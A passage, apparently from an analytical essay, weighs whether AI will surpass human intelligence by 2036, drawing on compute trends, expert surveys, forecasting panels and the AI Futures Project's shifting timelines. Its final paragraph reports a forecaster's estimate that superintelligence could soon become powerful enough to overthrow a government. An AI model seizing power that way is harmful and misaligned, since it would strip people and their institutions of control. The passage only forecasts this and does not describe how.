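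They also consider what would happen if spending stopped growing. Cheaper hardware and better algorithms would still cut the cost of any fixed AI task at least fourfold a year, so work that costs $1 billion today would cost less than $1,000 in ten years. Almost anyone could then afford the kind of computation that now produces a major mathematical proof, even if the best models never improved. That would change many jobs, but it wouldn't help with work that AI can't do at any price.

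Scaling alone may not even produce human-level intelligence. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, calls large language models "not a viable path" to it, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). He has long argued that a system trained mainly on text lacks the model of the physical world that people and animals use to plan.

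The DeepMind group partly agree. Developers now train a model on text, refine it, and then leave it unable to keep learning. The group describe a fairly broad consensus that this isn't enough, and that models still need better memory, continual learning and more robust decision-making. They expect researchers to add some of these to existing systems, whereas LeCun thinks language models are the wrong foundation.

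Even if he is right, ten years might be long enough to develop a replacement. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is only nine years old. But forecasters can't use past trends to predict when someone will think of a new design, so the need for one should lower the probability of success by 2036 and widen the range of predicted dates.

### Ten more years of the same

Suppose that effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year and that each tenfold increase keeps adding 14 ECI points, as the two trends together imply. (Cunningham and colleagues' figure of seven points for each tripling is almost the same rate.) If the growth rate halved, effective compute would grow by half an order of magnitude a year, or about 3.2-fold.

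| Result after ten years | Tenfold a year | Half that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute | 10 billion times today's | 100,000 times today's |
| Gain in ECI | 140 points | 70 points |
| Record ECI score | 314 | 244 |
| Gain as a multiple of the gap between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.9 | 1.5 |

Halving the growth rate cuts the projected gain by a factor of 100,000 in effective compute but only by half in ECI points. We can't tell from either number whether machines would surpass people, because nobody knows what score a system would need to do most paid cognitive work.

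If the required score is 48 points above today's record (the gap between GPT-4 and Fable 5.2), machines would reach it in spring 2030 at the full rate and in autumn 2033 at half the rate. If it is 100 points above, they would reach it in early 2034 at the full rate and in early 2041 at half. Halving the rate therefore changes the answer to the ten-year question only if the required score is between 70 and 140 points above the record, because machines would reach a lower score by 2036 at either rate and wouldn't reach a higher one by then even at the full rate.

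The required score therefore matters at least as much as the growth rate, though people argue much more about the growth rate. The extrapolation also assumes that models with higher ECI scores will eventually have the judgement and reliability that paid work needs. If those abilities don't improve along with the benchmarks, no ECI score will be enough to show that a model can do that work.

### Money, chips and power

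The full rate can't last ten years, because spending can't keep growing 2.5-fold a year. At that pace, spending in 2036 would be about 9,500 times what it is today. Even if companies spent only $100 billion this year, well below the true figure, they would have to spend $950 trillion in 2036, several times the output of the world economy.

But the trend could continue more slowly after that growth ends. If spending stayed flat, cheaper hardware and better algorithms would still multiply effective compute 4.5-fold a year, about two-thirds of the tenfold rate on a logarithmic scale. Growth would fall to half the tenfold rate on that scale if algorithmic improvement also slowed from threefold to about twofold a year. That could easily happen if better algorithms depend on ever-larger training runs, as the finding by Gundlach and others suggests.

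Growth already shows signs of slowing. Bogaart and colleagues report that the amount of new AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Some of the data suggest a further slowdown since then, but it isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a gap between generations of chips. Limits on power and building sites could also slow growth, as local opposition to American data centres has shown.

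Another source of growth may be running out. Reinforcement learning used to take up a small share of the computing power for training, so companies could expand it much faster than their total supply. Once it takes up a large share, it can grow only as fast as the total. For this reason, *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted that growth in time horizons, then about tenfold a year, would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Genewein and colleagues report that the later stages of training, which include reinforcement learning, have begun to use more computing power than the first stage.

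In a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his series on AI and compute, Ord also said he expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". The public trends don't show this slowdown yet. Time horizons were still doubling every three to four months in METR's November update, and the newest ECI record is above the trend. These figures make a sharp slowdown before 2027 unlikely, but they don't refute Ord's prediction about 2027 and later.

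### Whether the explosion matters

The economist Noah Smith argued in November on Noahpinion that people worry too much about whether there will be an intelligence explosion. He points out that nobody counts AI's three-year leap in mathematics, which Patel also cited, as an explosion. He expects that AI, at its current steady pace, will become superhuman in most domains in "a fairly small number of years", with robotics and other physical work following.

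Steady progress in AI could also have sudden effects. Smith points out that a technology often has little economic effect until it becomes useful enough to adopt, and then changes its part of the economy quickly. Electrification and computerised machines followed this pattern. An AI system that makes slightly too many mistakes to handle insurance claims might save an insurer nothing, while a slightly better one could take over most of the work.

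His argument relies heavily on mathematics, so it may overstate how soon AI will progress as far in fields where results are harder to check. He also argues that slowing AI down wouldn't help much against an explosion, because halving the pace would only move it from 2032 to 2037, or from 2028 to 2030. He calls such delays "small potatoes", which may be true if the outcome is the same either way, but a delay from 2032 to 2037 would make a forecast that ends in 2036 wrong.

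Smith also thinks it matters whether there is an explosion, because slowing AI down might give safety research time to catch up if progress is steady, but an explosion would leave that research behind immediately. If he is right, anyone deciding whether to slow AI down needs to know which kind of progress to expect.

Williams doubts that superintelligence will arrive within a few years, but he says responsible sceptics shouldn't deny abilities that AI systems already have or confidently predict that progress is about to stop. He notes that in a 2022 tournament, forecasters with excellent records gave AI only a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

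According to Williams, the best sceptical arguments show at most that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence weaker and more uneven, and social change more gradual than enthusiasts expect. They don't show that AI is heading in a different direction. The ten-year claim could still be wrong, because it is about speed. For example, machines might come to do most paid cognitive work, as enthusiasts expect, but not until 2045.

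The further machines still have to go to surpass human intelligence, the less progress would have to slow for them not to get there by the end of 2036. If they need one more gain as large as the one from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5.2, they would miss that date only if the ECI record rose by less than 5 points a year on average, about a third of its recent pace.

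## How surveys and forecasting panels handle a ten-year question

Nobody knows what benchmark score would show that machines had surpassed people, so trends in scores can't give a probability that this will happen by the end of 2036. The usual alternative is to ask people who follow AI. Most surveys report the year by which the chance reaches 50%, so readers have to estimate the probability for 2036 from that year.

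### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In October 2023 it wrote to people who had recently published at six leading AI research venues, and 2,778 of them answered, a reported response rate of 15%. The main question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* defines as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".

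That is stricter than most definitions of human-level AI, since it covers manual work and requires machines to do the work more cheaply than people. Respondents had to say when machines could do all this, whether or not anyone used them for it. They also had to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". This assumption excludes many of the defeaters that Chalmers set aside, such as a major war, so a forecaster has to account for them separately.

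Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, for example 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) points out that both steps involve judgement calls. The average may also match nobody's opinion. If one researcher gives 90% by 2036 and another gives 10%, the average is 50%.

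In 2023 the averaged forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. AI Impacts published its latest edition, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, the 50% date has moved to 2042. But the researchers answered in December 2024, before GPT-5 and most of the past two years' progress.

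| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

For the latest edition, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and about 10% of people replied. Those who didn't reply may think differently. Grace and colleagues checked for this in 2023 and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, but such a check can't show whether people who answer surveys about AI hold different opinions from those who don't. Portfolio notes that the survey probably also includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds people to invite.

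AI company staff seem to expect more from AI than the public does. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of Anthropic staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. More than half of the staff think AI could handle at least 80% of their current work by then, while only 5% of American workers think so about their own jobs. Anthropic's staff can use unreleased models, which is a good reason to listen to them, but people who expect little from AI are unlikely to apply for a job there.

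A different sample of researchers can also give very different answers. The news site Cybernews polled 103 of them in October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22% thought AGI already existed, while another 44% expected it within five years. Yet 52% thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% must have believed this while also thinking that AGI already existed or would within five years. The poll is too small to be strong evidence, and its definition of AGI (a well-trained person's level on a wide range of intellectual tasks) is much easier to meet than AI Impacts' standard.

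### Every task or every occupation

In every survey in the AI Impacts table, researchers expected machines to be able to do every occupation decades later than every task, and the gap was still 56 years in the latest survey. The two dates, shown in the last two columns, should be nearly the same. An occupation is made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too.

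Grace and colleagues don't know why. They assigned many of the questions at random, so the gap probably doesn't come from differences between the respondents. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue undisturbed, but that can't explain much of the gap unless researchers think a disaster is very likely. The order of the questions may matter more. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured a machine doing the hardest job they can think of will probably give a later date than someone thinking about "every task" in the abstract.

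It isn't obvious which answer is better, since thinking about particular jobs may correct a careless first guess or lead people to dwell on one difficult case. For the ten-year question, the two answers differ by about a factor of three. In the 2023 survey, the averaged forecast for all occupations didn't reach 10% until 2037, while a smooth curve through the two published points for all tasks (10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047) gives about 30% by the end of 2036.

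### Asking for a year or for a probability

Grace and colleagues also asked the question in two ways. They gave half of the respondents probabilities and asked for years ("by what year is there a 50% chance?"), and gave the rest years and asked for probabilities ("how likely is it within 20 years?"). In 2023, respondents who supplied years put the 50% date for all tasks 17 years away, while those who supplied probabilities put it 34 years away. The published forecast combines both groups.

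AI Impacts found the same pattern in 2016 and 2022, so it isn't a fluke. It suggests that many researchers don't have a settled probability distribution in mind and make one up from the details in the question. "Will this happen by the end of 2036?" supplies the year and asks for a probability, which is the form that makes AI seem further away. Someone who works backwards from a survey's 50% date will tend to get a higher probability for 2036 than someone who asks people about 2036 directly.

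### What researchers expect after human-level AI

Survey respondents also judged the argument for an intelligence explosion: if AI did nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. In 2016, 29% thought the argument was likely to be broadly correct and 50% thought it unlikely, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). In 2022 and 2023, the median answer was "even chance".

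This supports the mechanism but doesn't indicate when it would begin, because the question assumes that AI already does nearly all the research. Respondents were more doubtful about a quick result. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession two years after high-level machine intelligence arrived, and 60% after thirty years. Even if high-level machine intelligence were certain to arrive in 2034, such a respondent would give superintelligence only about a 10% chance by 2036. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a similar timescale from experts questioned in 2012 and 2013, who expected superintelligence less than 30 years after human-level AI.

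Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, thinks the 10% figure "makes zero sense". He argues that if machines with a completely different design from ours can do everything better than we can, they will be vastly better from the first day. He overstates this, because a machine could beat people by a wide margin at most tasks and only just beat them at the last few. But 10% after two years does seem low, since companies could by then run huge numbers of these machines on AI research. Respondents may not have thought hard about the assumption they were given.

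### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a series of monthly surveys of experts and the general public (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The panel also includes superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-range questions, mostly about geopolitics.

In April and May 2026, FRI asked how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and when that would happen if it did. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the results:

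| | Experts (median) | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it happens before 2100 | 80% | 80% |
| If so, a 25% chance by | 2039 | not given |
| If so, a 50% chance by | 2050 | 2047 |
| If so, a 75% chance by | 2065 | not given |

FRI defines AGI as a system on sale that does better than nine out of ten professionals on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour. (A footnote to the same post describes a higher standard, beating the best human performance on the vast majority of such tasks.) AI Impacts' standard is harder in most respects, since it includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people, yet its respondents gave an earlier date. If the two groups of experts had agreed about AI's prospects, AI Impacts' respondents would have given the later date.

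FRI's 80% is a probability about how its panel will vote, and half the panel might not agree that AGI exists until some time after it does, or might agree too early. In 2025, FRI made a more serious mistake with a similar question. It asked what percentage of panellists would say at the end of 2030 that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid, then reported the answers as probabilities. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) pointed out the mistake. Someone who is certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid, without giving rapid progress a 23% chance. FRI corrected its report, according to a note on its *Introducing LEAP*. The AGI question avoids this mistake because it asks for the chance that the share of panellists who say AGI exists will pass a fixed threshold.

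FRI also asked a question that comes closer to the singularity. It uses the forecaster Nate Silver's scale, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. On average, experts gave AI an 11% chance of reaching level 10 by 2040, and superforecasters gave it 8.5%.

### From 2050 back to 2036

If there is an 80% chance that the panel will recognise AGI before 2100, and a 50% chance that it will do so by 2050 if it does so at all, then the chance by 2050 is 80% times 50%, or 40%. The chance by 2036 depends on how that 40% is spread over the years up to 2050.

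The simplest assumption is a constant hazard rate, which means that AGI has the same chance of arriving each year if it hasn't arrived already. A 40% chance over the 24 years from 2026 to 2050 leaves a 60% chance of no AGI, which works out to a hazard rate of about 2.1% a year. The chance of no AGI in the first ten years is 0.6 raised to the power 10/24, or 81%, which leaves about 19% for AGI by the end of 2036. This is only an illustration, and the panel's members don't necessarily assume a constant rate.

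A constant hazard is a strange assumption for a technology that improves every year. If the hazard starts at zero and rises by the same amount each year, the same 40% by 2050 leaves only about 8% by 2036. FRI's figure for 2039 helps to choose between these. It implies a 20% chance by that year (80% times 25%), which is less than a constant hazard would give but more than one that starts from zero:

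| Assumption | By 2036 | By 2039 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 19% | 24% | 40% |
| Hazard that rises steadily from zero | 8% | 14% | 40% |
| Smooth curve through the panel's own figures | 14% | 20% | 40% |

The smooth curve is the best reading of the three, but the hazard could also rise and then fall. Ord expects progress to slow after 2027. Someone who agrees with him might think that today's methods will either produce AGI in the next few years or stall for lack of money and chips, in which case most of the 20% would come before 2036. The published figures therefore cap the probability for 2036 at 20% but don't set a lower limit.

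Another problem is that 80% and 2050 are both medians, and multiplying medians can give a different result from the panel's average probability. Suppose three panellists give AGI a 50%, 80% and 95% chance before 2100 and, if it comes, a 2%, 10% and 60% chance that it comes by 2036. Multiplying the medians gives 8%. Multiplying each panellist's own two numbers gives 1%, 8% and 57%, which average 22%. If experts who are confident about AGI also expect it sooner, as seems likely, the average probability on the real panel may be well above 14%.

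The wording of the question matters even more than the shape of the curve. The next table applies a constant hazard to each group's published date and gives the chance over ten years:

| Answer | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|
| AI Impacts 2024, all tasks by 2042 | 32% |
| AI Impacts 2024, all occupations by 2098 | 9% |
| AI Impacts 2023, all tasks, from people who supplied years | 33% |
| AI Impacts 2023, all tasks, from people who supplied probabilities | 18% |
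| FRI experts, 40% by 2050 | 19% |

Anyone who quotes one of these numbers as what experts think about 2036 has made a choice that the experts didn't make.

### Metaculus

Metaculus, a forecasting website open to anyone, combines its users' answers into a community prediction. On its question list of 26 July 2026, the median date was August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". By the second estimate, general AI is more likely than not to arrive by 2036.

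The written resolution criteria for these questions don't describe a machine that surpasses people at most work. The weaker question, Metaculus' *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised*, requires a single system that can do several specified tasks. A public demonstration or a "confident credible statement" from the developers would settle it. The question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide any dispute by majority vote.

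The stricter question is *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which the user Anthony opened in 2020. A copy on Manifold, another forecasting site, reproduces some of its criteria. Among other things, the system has to pass a two-hour Turing test in which it exchanges text, images and audio with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine. At least some humans must be able to meet each requirement. A system could meet them all and still fail FRI's test because it was, for example, only mediocre at tax law.

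Metaculus's October 2032 date and FRI's 2050 date therefore differ partly because they are forecasts of different events. They also differ because Metaculus forecasters are self-selected, and many take part because they follow AI closely. Someone would have to ask both groups the same question to separate the two effects.

The forecast for the stricter question has shifted by years, which is a reason not to read too much into its current date. Grace and colleagues report that its median was 2039 in 2023. The Metaculus date was April 2030 by early 2025, but June 2033 in October 2025, with a range from 2028 to 2045. Longterm Wiki recorded September 2032 in March 2026. During 2025, forecasters moved the date to about three years later, even though AI was progressing faster on benchmarks than most of them expected.

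### The record so far

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined a collection of old predictions of human-level AI and found that many put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. A prediction that far ahead can attract attention now without being tested soon. Experts' predictions were also much like those of non-experts. According to Breezy Scroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction*, the philosopher Émile Torres made a similar complaint about the 2023 survey, citing 2012 research in which experts had been no more accurate than the public about AI in the long term.

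The newest forecasts fall inside that range. AI Impacts' respondents put high-level machine intelligence 18 years away in 2024, and in 2026 FRI's experts put AGI 24 years away and its superforecasters 21. This clustering is a reason to distrust a lone pundit who says "twenty years", but a habit of naming that distance doesn't explain the surveys very well. Earlier surveys gave much longer distances. Researchers said 45 years in 2016, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (Horowitz, 2022) reports a 50% date of 2060 from a survey in late 2019, about 40 years away. A habitual distance would also push the date back by a year every year, but the date for all tasks moved 19 years earlier between 2016 and 2024.

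Researchers have misjudged nearer milestones in both directions. AI Impacts asked about the same 18 tasks in 2016 and again in 2022 and 2023, and the later respondents expected 15 of them later than the first group had. Since then, most errors have gone the other way. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts with about 18 months of results, including his own forecasts as a member of FRI's panel:

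| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

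Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, Todd finds, while experts did somewhat better. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

The largest miss was in mathematics. In the December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one, though mathematicians haven't yet fully checked the proof. A mathematician working with Claude has since proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of these problems, but whether that counts depends on how much human help is allowed. If the yearly chance of a first success were constant, a median of 2054 would imply a chance of under 5% in the first two years.

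The table is weaker evidence than it appears that the panels are underestimating AGI by a similar amount. All four misses come from the same 18 months and share some causes, so they are closer to one surprise than four. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. FRI's definition of AGI covers every non-physical occupation, so the slow changes in the economy are at least as relevant as the fast progress on tests. The record is a good reason to put the probability for 2036 somewhat above the panel's 14%, though we can't tell from it how far above.

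FRI's panellists have changed their forecasts only a little. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the experts who answered both times raised their expected level for AI on Silver's scale from 7.86 to 8.06. Superforecasters raised theirs about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89, and they now expect AGI slightly sooner than the experts do.

### Why ten years is different

Superforecasters have a track record because short-range questions produce many results. Someone who answers a hundred one-year questions every year has a thousand scores after a decade, enough to tell skill from luck. With ten-year questions, they would wait a decade for the first score. Asking a hundred ten-year questions at once wouldn't help much if they were all about AI, since a single breakthrough or collapse in investment could decide most of them.

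Forecasting ten years ahead may also take different skills from forecasting six months ahead. Starting from how often similar events happen and adjusting for the news usually works for a six-month question, but there is no such base rate for machines surpassing people. The accuracy of a ten-year forecast depends mostly on whether the forecaster understands what drives progress, and a good record of predicting elections is little evidence of that. AI researchers know more about the causes, but they have no better record at this range. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five groups of forecasters, found that all of them had shortened their estimates in recent years and that none seemed especially reliable. It concluded that the forecasts neither confirm nor rule out AGI arriving soon.

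Forecasters can partly get around this problem by asking intermediate questions that bear on the long-range one but resolve within a few years. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey that asks for forecasts one year ahead, partly to track whether AI is starting to automate its own research, as in the AI 2027 scenario. FRI wrote one round of its questions to get forecasts about the same kind of automation, as it explains in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. It has also asked when a model will succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person eight hours. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the public 2037, so the answer will show within a few years which group judged the pace of progress better.

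Intermediate questions are most useful when people with different views of 2036 expect different answers. Cunningham and colleagues report that in August 2025, experts and superforecasters gave an 8% to 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 15% chance by 2036. She thinks this acceleration has a 50% chance of happening if AGI is coming by then, and a 10% chance if it isn't. Overall, she gives the acceleration a 16% chance, which is within the panel's range. She should raise her probability of AGI by 2036 from 15% to 47% if the acceleration happens, and lower it to 9% if it doesn't.

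She has to write down the 50% and the 10% before 2029, because afterwards it will be easy to think the result was inevitable. Success on a benchmark that everyone expects AI to master would barely change her forecast. If she had given AI a 90% chance of mastering it in a world with AGI by 2036 and an 80% chance in a world without it, success would raise her 15% only to 17%.

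## Forecasts built from models, and why their dates move

The AI Futures Project, the small group behind AI 2027, calculates its dates in steps, whereas a survey respondent can name a year without explaining it. A critic can therefore reject one step and see how the answer changes. The group's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, and his colleague Eli Lifland publish separate forecasts from the same model. In under two years they have moved their dates later and then earlier again, and it isn't obvious whether that counts for or against them.

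In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Alexander imagine a company whose AI agents speed up its research until, around mid-2027, it progresses ten times as fast as it would without them. The company then builds a superhuman AI researcher, and superintelligence follows by the end of the year.

### From time horizons to superintelligence

In December 2025 the group published a new model, which AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) introduces. It works roughly like this:

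1. Extend the trend in METR's time horizons.
2. Choose the horizon at which AI becomes an "automated coder", meaning that an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software.
3. Speed up research as AI takes over the coding and then improves at "research taste", which is judgement about what to try.
4. Continue at the faster pace and read off the dates of later milestones.

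One of those milestones is the superhuman AI researcher. A company with such a system would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Another is "top-expert-dominating AI", which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The choices in the first two steps matter a great deal. METR's horizon at 80% success reached three hours in April 2026. If it simply kept doubling, and a year of work is 2,000 hours, it would reach the required length on these dates:

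| Horizon an automated coder needs | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Three years of work | April 2031 | December 2029 |
| One year of work | Summer 2030 | Spring 2029 |

In April 2026 Kokotajlo switched from the assumptions at the top left of this table to those at the bottom right, which makes the date almost two years earlier. His published dates are earlier than the table's because the full model also lets progress accelerate.

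Part of that acceleration comes from an assumption that each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the last. The group argues that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so the curve must reach infinity at a finite date if such an AI ever arrives. A reader with a background in physics objected on the AI Futures Project site that no human has an infinite horizon either. An engineer who spends a quarter of a 40-year career on engineering does ten years of it, so an AI with a horizon beyond ten years would already be superhuman. With steady four-month doublings, the 80% horizon would reach ten years in the summer of 2030. The objection seems right, so choosing between a steady curve and an accelerating one requires evidence, since the definition doesn't settle it.

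The group has conceded much of this. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does, and called this a "huge weakness". They also accepted that disagreement about the curve's shape can lead to vastly different predictions.

### Five sets of dates

| Published | Forecast | Main reason for the change |
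|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Scenario set in 2027, though Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion was 2028 | His median had been 2027 when work began the previous summer |
| December 2025 | Automated coder in May 2031, superintelligence in July 2034 | Less speed-up expected before AI does all the coding |
| April 2026 | Automated coder in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) or mid-2030 (Lifland) | Faster growth in horizons and, for Kokotajlo, a lower requirement |
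| August 2026 | Slightly earlier; Kokotajlo gave a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance before 2029 | New methods based on coding speed and revenue |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

When the scenario came out, its date was already earlier than its lead author's median estimate. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained that the team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the most likely single year, and because changing it would have been annoying. Someone can give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still expect the event to come later. Many readers missed this distinction, so the first "delay" partly corrected their misreading of the forecast. The Independent quotes Kokotajlo as writing, when the December model came out, that his timelines were longer than 2027 when the scenario was published and "now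 they are a bit longer still".

The December dates in the table come from 一色 (2026), *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, an article on a Japanese technology site. The article attributes the delay to shortages of power, data centres and chips, but the group itself said the main reason was that it had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before AI could do all the coding.

Three months later the dates moved earlier again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) brought his forecast for an automated coder forward from late 2029, and Lifland brought his forward from early 2032. METR had released a revised set of tasks on which the trend was steeper, and new models had stayed on that trend. Anyone can check those measurements. But Kokotajlo also cut the required horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He may have been right to do so,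 but outsiders can't check that step in the same way.

The August update added two ways of estimating when the automated coder will arrive that don't depend on time horizons. One uses the revenue of AI companies. The other, which the group preferred, takes how many times faster a company's engineers work with AI than they would without it, subtracts one to get the gain, and extends the gain's growth. If engineers go from 1.5 times to twice as fast in six months, the gain has doubled from 0.5 to 1, and the method predicts three times as fast after another six months and five times after a year. Its weak point is the starting figure, because engineers are poor judges of how much AI helps them.

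### The November revision

METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November. Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. Lifland's median had been about 2030. The group gave top-expert-dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

They took METR's results to mean that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it would without AI's help, which put AI's effect on research five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. (Starting from the measured 1.9 instead of a full doubling gives about 1.6.) Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of an effect that large by November at under 4%.

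Several methods then gave similar dates for the superhuman researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July to September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much faster AI makes them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
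| Keep only the model's runs that match a 1.7-fold effect | February 2027 |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them rely on figures from Anthropic or on METR's interpretation of those figures. A single error could therefore move several of the dates together.

The last row includes only the rare simulated histories in which AI already speeds up progress that much. In the typical one of these, AI's research taste had matched a median human researcher's by September 2026. But researchers at OpenAI credited people with every important idea behind GPT-6 Astra, which came out that month. Anthropic may be ahead of OpenAI, but this is a reason to suspect that these runs match METR's number for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues found that the date moved later when they also required the runs to match a smaller effect in May.

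A surprise of this size is also a reason to doubt the measurement. Suppose Kokotajlo's 4% was reasonable, and METR was five times as likely to report such a result if AI's effect really was that large as if it was smaller. The report should have raised his 4% to only 17%. To reach an even chance, he would need evidence 24 times as likely if the effect was that large as if it was smaller. A revision as large as the group's makes sense mainly if its members had lost confidence in the model that produced the 4%, and to some extent they had. They looked for what was wrong with it but came to no strong conclusions, and they warned that their hurried post might contain errors.

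Zvi Mowshowitz thought the group had moved in the right direction but too far. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under 50%", and said that, without a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

### Grades and criticisms

The group graded AI 2027's predictions for 2025 and concluded that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's speed. At that pace, an event the scenario places two years after publication would take just over three, and Kokotajlo calculated in April that the automated coder would arrive in 2028.

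A critic at the newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. Revenue was at 80% of what the group had predicted for that point, but the speed-up that AI gave to work was at only 17%. One of the scenario's authors replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction, which closes the smaller gap. If METR is right, the larger gap closed in November, when AI's effect on research went from being furthest behind the scenario to five months ahead of it, though the earlier and later figures may not measure quite the same thing. Either way, a 65% average of quantities that range from 17% to 80% isn't reliable for predicting when any one of them will arrive.

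The gap Naam found between benchmarks and real research also counts against the AI 2027 scenario, because he includes it among the forecasts that overestimate how long a task AI can handle in practice.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the gap is smaller and isn't growing quickly, with horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies only two or three times shorter than on METR's tests. On software tasks that are cheap and easy to check, horizons seem to be about 20 times longer than on METR's tests. The author had expected them to be four times longer and says this was a mistake.

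By these estimates, AI's time horizon is 40 to 60 times longer on the tasks that suit it best than on ordinary ones. That gap is between five and six doublings. At one doubling every four months, a forecaster's date can shift by about two years depending on which tasks he thinks AI research resembles. Naam's larger gap deserves more weight than Redwood's because he works from company records. His criticism weakens the April dates, which depend on time horizons, more than the November dates, which mostly don't. But the November dates rely on Anthropic's capability index, which also favours tasks that are easy to grade.

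### Forecasts from outside the project

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training chatbots on human feedback and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave a warning in November 2026, speaking only for himself. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi, 2026) reports Patel's summary of Christiano's view that, without a slowdown, there is a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year.

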